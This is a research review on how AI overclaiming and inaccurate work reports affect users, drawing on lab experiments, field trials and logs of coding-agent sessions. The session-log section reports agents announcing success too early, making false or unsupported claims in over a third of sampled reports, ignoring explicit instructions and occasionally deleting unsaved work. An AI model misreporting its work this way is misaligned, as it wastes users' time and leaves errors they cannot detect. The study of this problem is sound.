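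AI made people 10 seconds slower on the easy tasks (70.2 seconds, compared with 60.2 without it). The AI's mistakes can't explain this, because Yu and colleagues had removed wrong and careless answers from the data. In terms of the cost model, the time spent trying the AI (*a*) was greater than the time needed to do the job without it (*E*), so the AI would not have been worth using even if it never failed. OpenAI's hundredfold speed figure for GDPval could lead users to make the same error on a larger scale, by overlooking the time they would spend using the AI.

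In the first study, people predicted that they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but others who had the choice used it for 47%. In the third study, participants had to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then could choose for the next two. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, so using AI had made their beliefs about it less accurate, at least for the few minutes the study lasted.

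Losing ten seconds on a sum hardly matters, and these results don't show what happens in work that takes hours. Participants assigned to AI in the second study also had to send a prompt even if they didn't need to. As with the programmers, the source of the mistaken belief is unknown, but it seems specific to AI, since a comparison group expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only about 11 seconds.

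### False descriptions and stated accuracy

"AI washing" means advertising a product as AI-powered when the AI does little or nothing. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse in three rounds. In one round, the students were told they were using just a mouse. In the other two, they were told that an AI system was helping, though neither system was real. One was a machine-learning model that supposedly smoothed and sped up the cursor, and the other was an AI that supposedly adjusted it using signals from a sensor on the student's other hand.

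Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other settings, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each fake AI. Their measured performance, which combined speed and accuracy, was practically the same in all three rounds. No student suspected the deception, even when asked about it directly, and one praised the first fake AI for requiring smaller hand movements.

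This experiment isolates the effect of a seller's false claim, since only the description changed. It shows that such a claim can raise expectations even of a device people use every day. But the students couldn't lose anything by believing it, because they couldn't choose a better mouse or pay too much for this one, and they had no work to check. With 28 people, the study could also have missed a small effect on performance.

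Neither experience nor warnings reliably correct such expectations. In the two experiments in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), 369 and 100 participants solved word puzzles with the supposed help of an AI that did not exist. They expected to do better with it, and still thought they had done better after they finished. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that participants who were told an AI would make them worse at a letter-recognition task still expected to do well with it. Users may therefore expect too much of an AI even if its seller says nothing false, and a short disclaimer may not be enough to correct their expectations.

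A stated accuracy rate resembles the claims a seller might put in a brochure. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed affected their trust in it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a similar experiment in which stated and observed accuracy affected trust substantially, while the confidence score attached to each prediction had hardly any effect. If this holds more widely, a false accuracy rate could mislead users more than a series of overconfident forecasts, though misplaced trust does not always lead to a loss.

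People also underuse a good system even after hearing how accurate it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by copying all its answers. When they also saw the AI's explanations, they got 48.8% right, though their confidence rose.

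Exaggeration might help some users. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when the researchers presented the AI as more confident than it was. This makes sense if the AI is better than the user and the user trusts it too little. The same exaggeration does harm when the AI is worse than the user, and a user who cannot tell which of them is better cannot know whether the exaggeration helps.

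### How sure the system sounds

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how a confident tone affects users. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Some participants also saw answers from a fictional "AI System A". These were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. One group saw them with no expression of uncertainty. Another group saw the same answers, but half of them opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

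| What participants saw | Agreed with the system | Right overall | Right when the system was right | Right when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Doubt expressed in half the answers | 75% | 73% | 92% (plain), 89% (doubtful) | 44% (plain), 52% (doubtful) |

When the AI expressed doubt, users' overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, to about the level of people with no AI. Kim and colleagues had placed the doubt at random, as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so doubt that tracked the system's real errors should help more. The wording also matters. With impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but", accuracy was 68%, not significantly better than with plain answers.

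When an AI expresses doubt, it seems to help by getting people to check the answer. Participants without AI reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw only answers that expressed no doubt. In the group that saw some answers expressing doubt, people reported searching for 34% of the questions with those answers and 23% of the rest.

These results give a rough estimate, based on people, of *d*, the chance that a user notices a failure. The best evidence so far came from AI reviewers. If users who answer correctly despite a wrong answer from the system count as noticing, *d* was about 0.33 with plain answers and 0.52 with answers that expressed doubt. In the cost model's worked example, where an unnoticed failure does $2,000 of harm, that increase in *d* would cut the average cost of a failure from about $1,500 to $1,220. The estimate is rough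 because the breakdown by right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis.

A plain "Yes" is not an explicit claim about ability, so this experiment isolates the effect of tone rather than that of a false statement. The system was also no more accurate than a coin flip, so any doubt about its answers was warranted. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedging would mostly lead users to check correct answers.

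A model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, is often a better guide to whether the answer is right than the explanation it gives users. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared three models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, while the readers' confidence scored only about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

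Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording. Readers trusted answers that began with "I am sure" much more than those that began with "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text made them no better at spotting errors. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers judged the answers noticeably more accurately. Models tend not to provide such wording unprompted, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they systematically fail to convey their uncertainty.

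But the matched wording did not help readers get more questions right. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer was right in 39%. Most had no special knowledge of the subject and nothing to consult, whereas the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the web. An honest warning protects users from harm only if they have a better source to consult, which is why the cost model includes an expert.

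### Learning to discount overconfidence

Users who see enough results can learn to correct for an overconfident system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. The AI was right half the time in every group, but in one group the researchers shifted its stated confidence upwards.

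In the first ten rounds, people with the overconfident AI judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 62% for people whose AI's confidence had not been shifted. By the last ten rounds the figures were 87% and 86%, so the overconfidence was no longer making users' judgments less accurate.

Li and Steyvers's participants learned under very favourable conditions. They found out immediately after each judgement whether the AI had been right. The AI's confidence was shifted, but it still separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect judge would have scored 97%. The coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave estimates that barely separated right from wrong. A user who receives a false work report may also learn of the error weeks later or not at all. Li and Steyvers's results therefore offer some reassurance about forecasts on frequent, quickly checked tasks, but little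 about forecasts on long ones.

### From one success to the next task

Users also judge a system by watching what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise from a single answer. They asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task.

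For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change how well people expected it to do on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, should have almost no effect on what they expect of its arithmetic. People go wrong when two tasks look related to them but are not related for the model. One model, Llama-2 70B, correctly worked out who was playing where in a puzzle about a football team, which raised people's confidence that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed the second one. It also solved a problem about consumer spending and then failed at basic arithmetic.

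Wrong answers are more likely than right ones to change people's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to predict when people would change their minds, and it predicted a 46% chance after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A false work report therefore not only leaves an error in the work but also hides the error from the user, who would have learned most about the system from seeing it.

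A more capable model can be worse in use if people overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users may correctly use the first only for arithmetic but wrongly trust the second with all of mathematics. The second model would then get a larger share of its users' tasks wrong, even though it is at least as good at every task.

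To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched eight models' answers. If a person gives a model a probability *b* of answering correctly, the score is *b* when the answer is right and

*α*(1 − *b*)

when it is wrong, where *α* is the weight placed on mistakes. A user with these priorities should hand over a question only if *b* is above *α*/(1 + *α*), the same rule as for a model deciding whether to guess under a penalty. With *α* at 1, so that the threshold is 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569 out of a possible 1. With the threshold at 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392. The gap is small, the beliefs are predictions from the trained model, and all eight systems are long out of date. Still, the result suggests that greater ability does not by itself protect users from expecting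 too much.

People in this study drew the wrong conclusion from real answers, though nobody had made a false claim. A seller could mislead buyers in the same way with a demonstration chosen so that everything works. How much users would lose depends on whether they act on what they infer, and there is some evidence that they may not. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an AI tool made its mistakes on either easy or hard tasks. This affected how well participants expected the tool to perform but made no significant difference to how much they relied on it.

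## Field experiments with professionals and small businesses

Field experiments give AI to people doing their own jobs or similar work. The main ones compared people who had AI with people who did not, and none compared an honest system with one that overclaimed. The effect of a truthful statement of the system's limits therefore has to be inferred from what the users knew and did. Some of the studies found large gains, which also matter here because a warning that discourages users from using a helpful tool would deprive them of those gains.

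### Suggested replies in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during text chats, which the agents could use or ignore. The company did not assign access at random, so the study compared agents who already had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it.

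Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. Business Data Solutions (2026), summarizing the study, puts the least skilled agents' gain at about 30%. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this pattern to the assistant's suggestions, which drew on the work of the most productive agents and so offered beginners more new information than they offered the best agents.

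Customers also became more polite and less likely to ask for a manager. False assurances can reduce such requests too, but better service seems a more likely explanation here, since agents resolved more issues and an earlier version of the paper (2023) found that customers' mood improved.

GPT-3 helped the agents even though it was weak by later standards. Checking a suggestion took a glance, and rejecting a bad one took seconds. A trained person read every suggestion before it could reach a customer. A fuller statement of the system's limits would have changed little for beginners, but telling the best agents that they had little to learn from the assistant might have prevented their small loss of quality.

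### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from generating ideas to drafting a press release. The others judged which of a fictitious company's three brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had tested both sets of tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would do well on the shoe and badly on the brands. The spreadsheet in the brand case looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 missed them on a first pass.

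Chance decided whether a consultant worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training. Good performance counted towards bonuses.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: time for the first 17 tasks | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
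| Brands: time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brands: persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The brand case was well within the consultants' own ability, as the 84% shows, but access to AI made them worse at it.

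Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations for persuasiveness. Among wrong recommendations, those written without AI averaged 5.3 points, and access to GPT-4 raised the score by about 1.4 to 1.8 points. A client who received a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 would therefore have had less reason to doubt it. Many of the consultants themselves told Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing.

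In this experiment, the training came closest to a truthful statement of GPT-4's limits. Consultants in the brand arm saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems. They then did worse than the consultants who used GPT-4 without the training (60% against 71%), though the difference could be chance. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. But the same half hour also included advice on writing good prompts, so the caution may have helped while the advice did harm.

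The warning was also very general. The researchers knew something much more useful, namely that GPT-4 got this kind of case wrong when it relied on the spreadsheet and ignored the interviews. They could hardly tell participants that without ruining the experiment, but a seller that has tested a product on its customers' kind of work could give those customers a similarly specific warning. No one has tested how consultants would respond to one.

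On the shoe tasks the consultants made the opposite mistake, changing GPT-4's draft too much. Their work ranked about 17 percentile points lower for every 10% it diverged from the draft. This is only a correlation, and weaker consultants may have edited more. Still, it suggests that users need an accurate account of a system's strengths as well as its limits.

### An estimate of the avoidable loss

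The brand case allows a rough estimate of what users would gain by using AI only for the tasks it does well. The group with GPT-4 but no training is the better guide, since most users get no training. It was right 13.9 percentage points less often than the group without AI and finished 6.8 minutes sooner. Over 100 such cases, working without AI would prevent about 14 wrong recommendations and take 11.3 more hours, or 49 minutes for each error prevented.

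To turn this into money, suppose that an hour of a consultant's time costs $100 and that a wrong recommendation does $2,000 of harm, the figure from the cost model's worked example. The loss avoided per case is then

0.139 × $2,000 − 0.113 × $100 = $278 − $11 = $267.

Working without the AI saves money whenever a wrong recommendation costs more than about $81, which is a very low threshold for advice on where a company should invest.

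GPT-4 saved consultants 23 minutes on the shoe tasks, worth $39 at the same rate. If 80 of 100 assignments resemble the shoe tasks and 20 resemble the brand task, consultants who use AI for all of them save about $3,100 on the first kind but lose about $5,300 on the second. That leaves them roughly $2,200 worse off than if they hadn't used AI at all. Consultants who use it only for the first kind keep the whole $3,100. Using AI for everything loses money once more than about 13% of assignments resemble the brand task.

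These sums depend on several assumptions:

- One brand case stands for all the work that the AI does badly, and one set of shoe tasks for all the work it does well.
- Consultants who put the AI aside do as well as those who never had it.
- They know beforehand which assignments to keep from it, and finding out costs nothing.
- Every wrong recommendation does the same harm, and nobody catches it before the client acts.
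- The better quality of the shoe work has no money value. This makes the AI look worse than it was.

The third assumption is the weakest, because the consultants could not tell where the frontier was. If a truthful statement told them and only half acted on it, the saving would fall to about $133 a case. But a very good warning might save more than $267 by showing people how to use the AI properly on the brand case instead of giving up on the AI.

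The $267 also includes losses from using AI on an unsuitable task when nobody has overstated its abilities. In the experiment, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer with a convincing rationale, but nobody had claimed that it could solve the case. A seller who overclaimed would be responsible for whatever part of the loss came from steering such cases to the AI.

### Workers outside their own field

The consultants knew their trade, but employers have also hoped that AI will let people do work they never learned. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at IG Group, a British online trading company, by asking employees to outline and then write an investing article for the company's website. The participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI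 Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The researchers designed the experiment in 2024 and chose at random who got the company's own AI tool. IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the scores for the outlines.

| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
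| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the analysts, marketing specialists and technologists produced outlines that were about equally good, and better than those the analysts produced without it. The marketing specialists' articles were nearly as good as the analysts', but the technologists' fell about 13% short. AI barely improved the technologists' articles.

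The technologists could not tell a good draft from a bad one. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports from interviews that they had treated the article like technical documentation. They cut it below the length that search engines favour and removed the marketing language and the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Others, according to Harvard Business Review, pasted in what the tool produced. In both cases, *d* in the cost model was therefore low, whatever the tool's success rate.

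Whether the technologists lost anything depends on who would otherwise have written the article. Averaged over all participants, writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without, so a developer who has to write the article anyway gets the same quality about an hour sooner. The company loses only if it takes the article away from an analyst because it believes the AI has made the developer just as good. If the tool were described honestly, as producing drafts that need an editor who knows marketing, IG could have given the work to its marketing specialists with almost no loss of quality, on these results. The samples are small, however. If about half of the analysts had AI, the expert score of 3.96 comes from around six people.

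Working outside one's field does not always matter so much. BCG's *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* describes a test in which general consultants wrote code to clean up data, a job for data scientists. Those with AI reached 86% of the data scientists' benchmark, an improvement of 49 percentage points. One likely reason is that faulty code often stops with an error message, which gives an outsider some warning that a dull article would not.

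### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Small-business owners have no set of correct answers to check advice against, and they bear the losses if it is bad. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report an experiment with 640 business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. They gave 322 owners a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4. The other 318 got links to free business guides, which they seem to have ignored. The owners mostly sold food, clothing or farm produce, and made an average profit of about 19,550 shillings a month (roughly $140 at the time). They reported their sales and profits in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards.

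On average the adviser made no detectable difference to monthly profits, which later averaged 25,987 shillings with it and 25,699 without. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those above the median may have gained more than 15%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the loss among weaker businesses was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), though the gain among stronger ones fell just short (*p* = 0.09). The surveys covered only the first two or three months, so they could have missed investments that paid off later.

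A 2024 draft of the paper attributed the weaker owners' results to their asking harder questions. The published version drops this explanation, because weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. They differed in which advice they followed. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers by Otis and colleagues, each owner received a mix of generic suggestions and ideas fitted to the business. The weaker owners more often followed the generic ones, cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Among the stronger owners, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

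Reasonable advice, such as cutting prices, can lose money. Suppose a trader keeps 20 shillings of every 100 in sales after paying for the goods. A 10% price cut halves that profit, so the trader has to sell twice as much to earn the same amount. Whether customers will buy that much depends on the location and the competition, and the AI had only the information the trader typed.

One milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser proposed, among other things, a loyalty scheme, bulk discounts and an occasional "buy one get one free" offer, which would have meant selling milk at half price just after costs had risen. The seller then asked what else to stock and chose other dairy products. The adviser sensibly recommended starting with a small quantity, but the seller couldn't find a reliable supplier and customers disliked the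 new products. When the seller wrote that yoghurt had failed, the adviser's first suggestion was to make cheese. One case is not enough to conclude that the adviser caused the losses, but the adviser did give the seller lists of plausible options with little indication of which were likely to fail.

That was partly due to the model's instructions, which Otis and colleagues published. The researchers told the model to act as an "expert business mentor" and to give three to five strategies at a time, with the benefits of each, but they did not ask it for the risks.

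Before the owners started, the researchers warned them that the AI might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and urged them to think carefully about what to follow. Everyone with the adviser received this warning, so the experiment did not measure how much worse the results would have been without it, but it was not enough to protect the weaker businesses. It relied on owners to choose well, which some of them could not do. A warning given with the advice itself would have been more useful, for instance that the adviser did not know the owner's profit margin and that a 10% price cut might require double the sales. For high-stakes decisions, Otis and colleagues recommend passing the problem to a person.

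Newer evidence on small firms is more positive but weaker. The news site gentic.news reports a field experiment with 515 startups that links better results to knowledge of how to use AI, gained from case studies. If the report is right, telling firms accurately what AI can do for them is worth money, and honest disclosure includes this information as well as warnings. The payroll company Gusto, in *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses*, tracked about 7,700 small firms over nearly three years. Firms whose work shifted by 10 percentage points towards jobs exposed to AI had about 2.2% higher monthly revenue six months later. This was not an experiment, and growing firms may hire more people for such jobs whether or not AI helps them. Gusto's typical firm also takes in over $2 million a year, so the findings may not apply to a business as small as a milk seller's.

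### Old failure rates and current models

The systems that failed in these experiments are now two or more generations old, so the consultants' 14-point loss is not a reliable estimate of the effect of using AI today. A current model may well solve the brand case at the first attempt, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears. Even in 2023 the loss was not a general failure rate, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, and a different case would have produced a different number or even a gain.

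The difficulty of knowing where a model fails is likely to last longer, partly because of how models are trained. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who argues that models improve most in and around fields where a computer can verify the answer during training. If so, progress will stay uneven, and it will be slowest on problems like the Kenyan shopkeepers', where nobody can verify the advice until months later. Vafa and colleagues found that users judge what a model can do by what would be hard for a person. Users who learn one model's weak points by experience have to start again when the next model replaces it.

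When a model improves, its users can become less likely to notice the remaining failures. Suppose an old model fails at 40% of jobs, and its users expect failures and notice 80% of them, so eight flawed jobs in every hundred get through. Its successor fails at only 10%, but its users have stopped looking for failures and notice just 20% of them, so eight still get through. These figures are invented, though Lijo's AI reviewer did mostly stop checking once its instructions stated a low error rate. The successor is a much better tool, since it gets 90 jobs in every hundred right instead of 60, but its users send out as many flawed deliverables as before and trust them more.

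## Session logs and worker surveys on the time spent putting things right

The experiments so far compared finished work and rarely followed users while they repaired it. Logs of real programming sessions and surveys of how workers spend their week come closer to measuring that repair time. The logs contain the false claims but very little of the time users spend, while the surveys count hours without showing how many of them a false claim caused.

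### What programmers object to

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, covering September 2024 to April 2026. Programmers used the agent either inside a code editor or from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

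In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. That is about 3,640 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions. Programmers complained more often that the agent had ignored an explicit instruction (38.33%). In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

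Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints of all kinds became rarer per user message, but a growing share of them were about misreporting. This doesn't show that agents became less honest. If agents write better code, programmers have fewer other things to complain about, so the share rises even if false reports stay as common as before. Command-line sessions also became more common, and misreporting accounts for more of the complaints there (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in editors). The share also rose within each kind of session, but not by a statistically significant amount. Complaints of every kind are much less frequent at the command line, so complaints about false reports are rarer there too, at roughly 1.4 per 100 user messages compared with 2.7 in editors.

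Tang and colleagues judged that 90.50% of the episodes did no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting unsaved work. The severity labels are the least reliable part of the study, because the model that assigned them matched the experts only 64% of the time. A log also can't show damage that appeared after the session ended.

When the log showed a problem being solved, the agent usually needed an objection first (91.49% of cases) and rarely corrected itself (2.99%). This contrast is partly due to the method, which finds problems by looking for objections and so would mostly have missed mistakes that an agent caught before the user complained.

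### What follows a disputed report

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these misreporting episodes and kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They traced what happened next in 286 cases.

In one session, an agent added four files to a project's to-do list and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The user questioned the jump. The agent then checked the folder, found six old files and four new ones, and corrected the total to ten in the file that tracks the project's state. The correction had to go into a pull request, and the user had to download the updated version. The user also asked for more to-do items, but Yang and colleagues didn't count that request because it was new work. The four files were fine, so all the counted follow-up came from the false number.

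The disputed cases took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded activity. The median time was 5.57 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 32.31 minutes.

The 12.71 minutes cover the time the agent spent writing replies and running tools. They exclude the gap between each of its messages and the user's next one, so they leave out the work of one user who reported rebuilding the program and trying it again, only to find it still broken. If users spent two minutes reading and testing before each message (an invented figure), that would add 8.6 minutes per case. However, a user can do something else while the agent runs, so the 12.71 minutes aren't a lower limit on the user's time.

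Users would have spent some of the recorded time even if the agent had reported its work accurately. In the pull-request case at the start of this report, the agent had uploaded its work to the wrong place, and somebody would still have had to move it. The false "Done" added the time the user took to discover the mistake and any harm caused by the delay. Yang and colleagues did not separate the time spent fixing mistakes from the time added by false reports, and they had no accurately reported failures for comparison.

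The disputes also put users in a bad mood. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the messages users wrote in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The share is still 30.71% without the first objection in each dispute. Broken software annoys people even when an agent describes it honestly, so the false claims account for only part of the difference.

### A cost per report

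Yang and colleagues drew their sample of 435 work reports, 37.24% of which contained a false or unsupported claim, without waiting for a user to complain. Most of the faulty reports contained more than one such claim. If users noticed every such report and each one took the average time to deal with, the cost would be

0.3724 × 12.71 = 4.7 minutes of agent activity per report.

This is not an estimate of the total cost, because it leaves out the user's time, includes repairs that an honest agent would also have needed, and comes from cases serious enough for someone to complain about. The biggest problem is the assumption that users notice every false claim. When they miss one, they spend no time disputing it, but the error stays in the work and may do far more damage later.

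The two studies suggest that many false claims go unchallenged. Programmers objected to a false report about once in every five or six sessions. Yang and colleagues checked one report from each session they sampled and found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of them, and many sessions contain several reports. On these figures, roughly half or more of the faulty reports drew no visible objection. Some users may have fixed the problem without mentioning it, and some of the unsupported claims may have been true. The comparison is also loose because Tang and colleagues drew on a wider set of sessions. But the result fits the experiments on people and AI reviewers, in which the chance of noticing a failure (*d* in the cost model) was often well below 1.

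Software may be able to catch some of these claims before the user reads them. Yang and colleagues built a checker from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Both versions could read the log, but the checker also had a list of common kinds of false claim and a set format for its answers, and the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed. They did not test whether the checker saves users time.

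All these sessions come from programmers who agreed to publish their logs and probably follow their agents more closely than most. Programmers can also check code by running it, while a market analysis or a legal memo is harder to check.

### The workslop survey and its $9 million

The best-known figures for other office work come from a survey of *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. About 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and those workers reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

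The researchers turned these answers into money using the respondents' own estimates of time and salary. Their original article in Harvard Business Review, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, gives a cost of $186 per month, followed by a loss of over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. If every employee lost $186 a month, the yearly loss would be

$186 × 12 × 10,000 = $22.3 million.

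The result matches the published figure only when multiplied by 41%, the share of workers who had received workslop, which gives $9.2 million. The $186 is therefore the monthly cost per recipient, and the average across all employees is about $76 a month.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* confirms this reading with the phrase "per affected employee". But the company's main page on the subject, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, calls the $186 a "monthly cost per employee", and Jacobs repeats this in *Stop the workslop*, an article for accountants. An employer who multiplies $186 by its total number of employees will overestimate the monthly loss by a factor of almost two and a half.

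The $186 a month also can't be the cost of a single incident of about two hours, unless the recipients earn $96 an hour. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, it covers about 4.7 hours a month, or two to three incidents, which is roughly an hour a week for each person affected.

Even the correct total does not measure what AI costs an employer. Collins points out in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that people sent each other bad work before AI, and that colleagues who send AI slop would probably have sent slop anyway. He adds that the survey counts the bad work people noticed and leaves out any good work they received.

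A figure from BetterUp partly answers the first objection, but it makes the problem look much smaller. Alex Liebscher, a scientist at the company, told Jacobs that the two hours per instance are only "about 20 minutes more" than if the sender had not used AI. If that applies to the whole estimate, AI is responsible for about 17% of it, or $32 a month per recipient and $1.6 million a year for the organisation of 10,000. Even this leaves out any time the sender saved. If the sender saved half an hour by using AI and the recipient lost 20 minutes, the company gained ten minutes overall.

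BetterUp calls the $9 million a minimum because the figure excludes damaged relationships and staff turnover. In the survey, 42% of recipients said they trusted the sender less. These losses may well be real, but the survey provides no way to estimate their cost in dollars.

BetterUp, the sponsor, has an obvious interest in both the size of the problem and its diagnosis. It attributes workslop to overworked employees and vague orders to use AI, says a better AI tool won't prevent it, and recommends its own platform for developing staff. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, likewise blame management rather than the technology. Niederhoffer is BetterUp's chief scientist and Robichaux is its chief executive. They may be right about management, but their survey did not examine what the AI systems had told their users. A later round extended the research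 to nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and Britain, and BetterUp reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop.

### Hours spent supervising AI

Users also spend time on their own AI tools before anything reaches a colleague. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 people in the US, Britain and Australia who work mostly on computers. Respondents reported spending 6.4 hours a week on what the report calls "botsitting", the work of making AI usable:

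| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Finding and fixing its mistakes | 1.7 |
| Other, such as switching tools | 0.2 |

They also said that 36% of their AI sessions failed badly enough to need a restart or substantial rework.

Little of this time is clearly due to overclaiming. Users would still have to give an honest system as much background information and fix its mistakes. More truthful reports from the system would mainly save time on supervision, though careful users would still check important results. Respondents who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who gained least. Checking may make AI more useful, or these people may do work that needs more checking. Either way, it would be a mistake to count all 6.4 hours as waste.

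The survey's respondents also reported that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but it is unclear whether they had already subtracted the time they spent supervising it. If they hadn't, their net saving was 4.6 hours. METR's survey of technical workers gives reason to doubt such self-reported savings.

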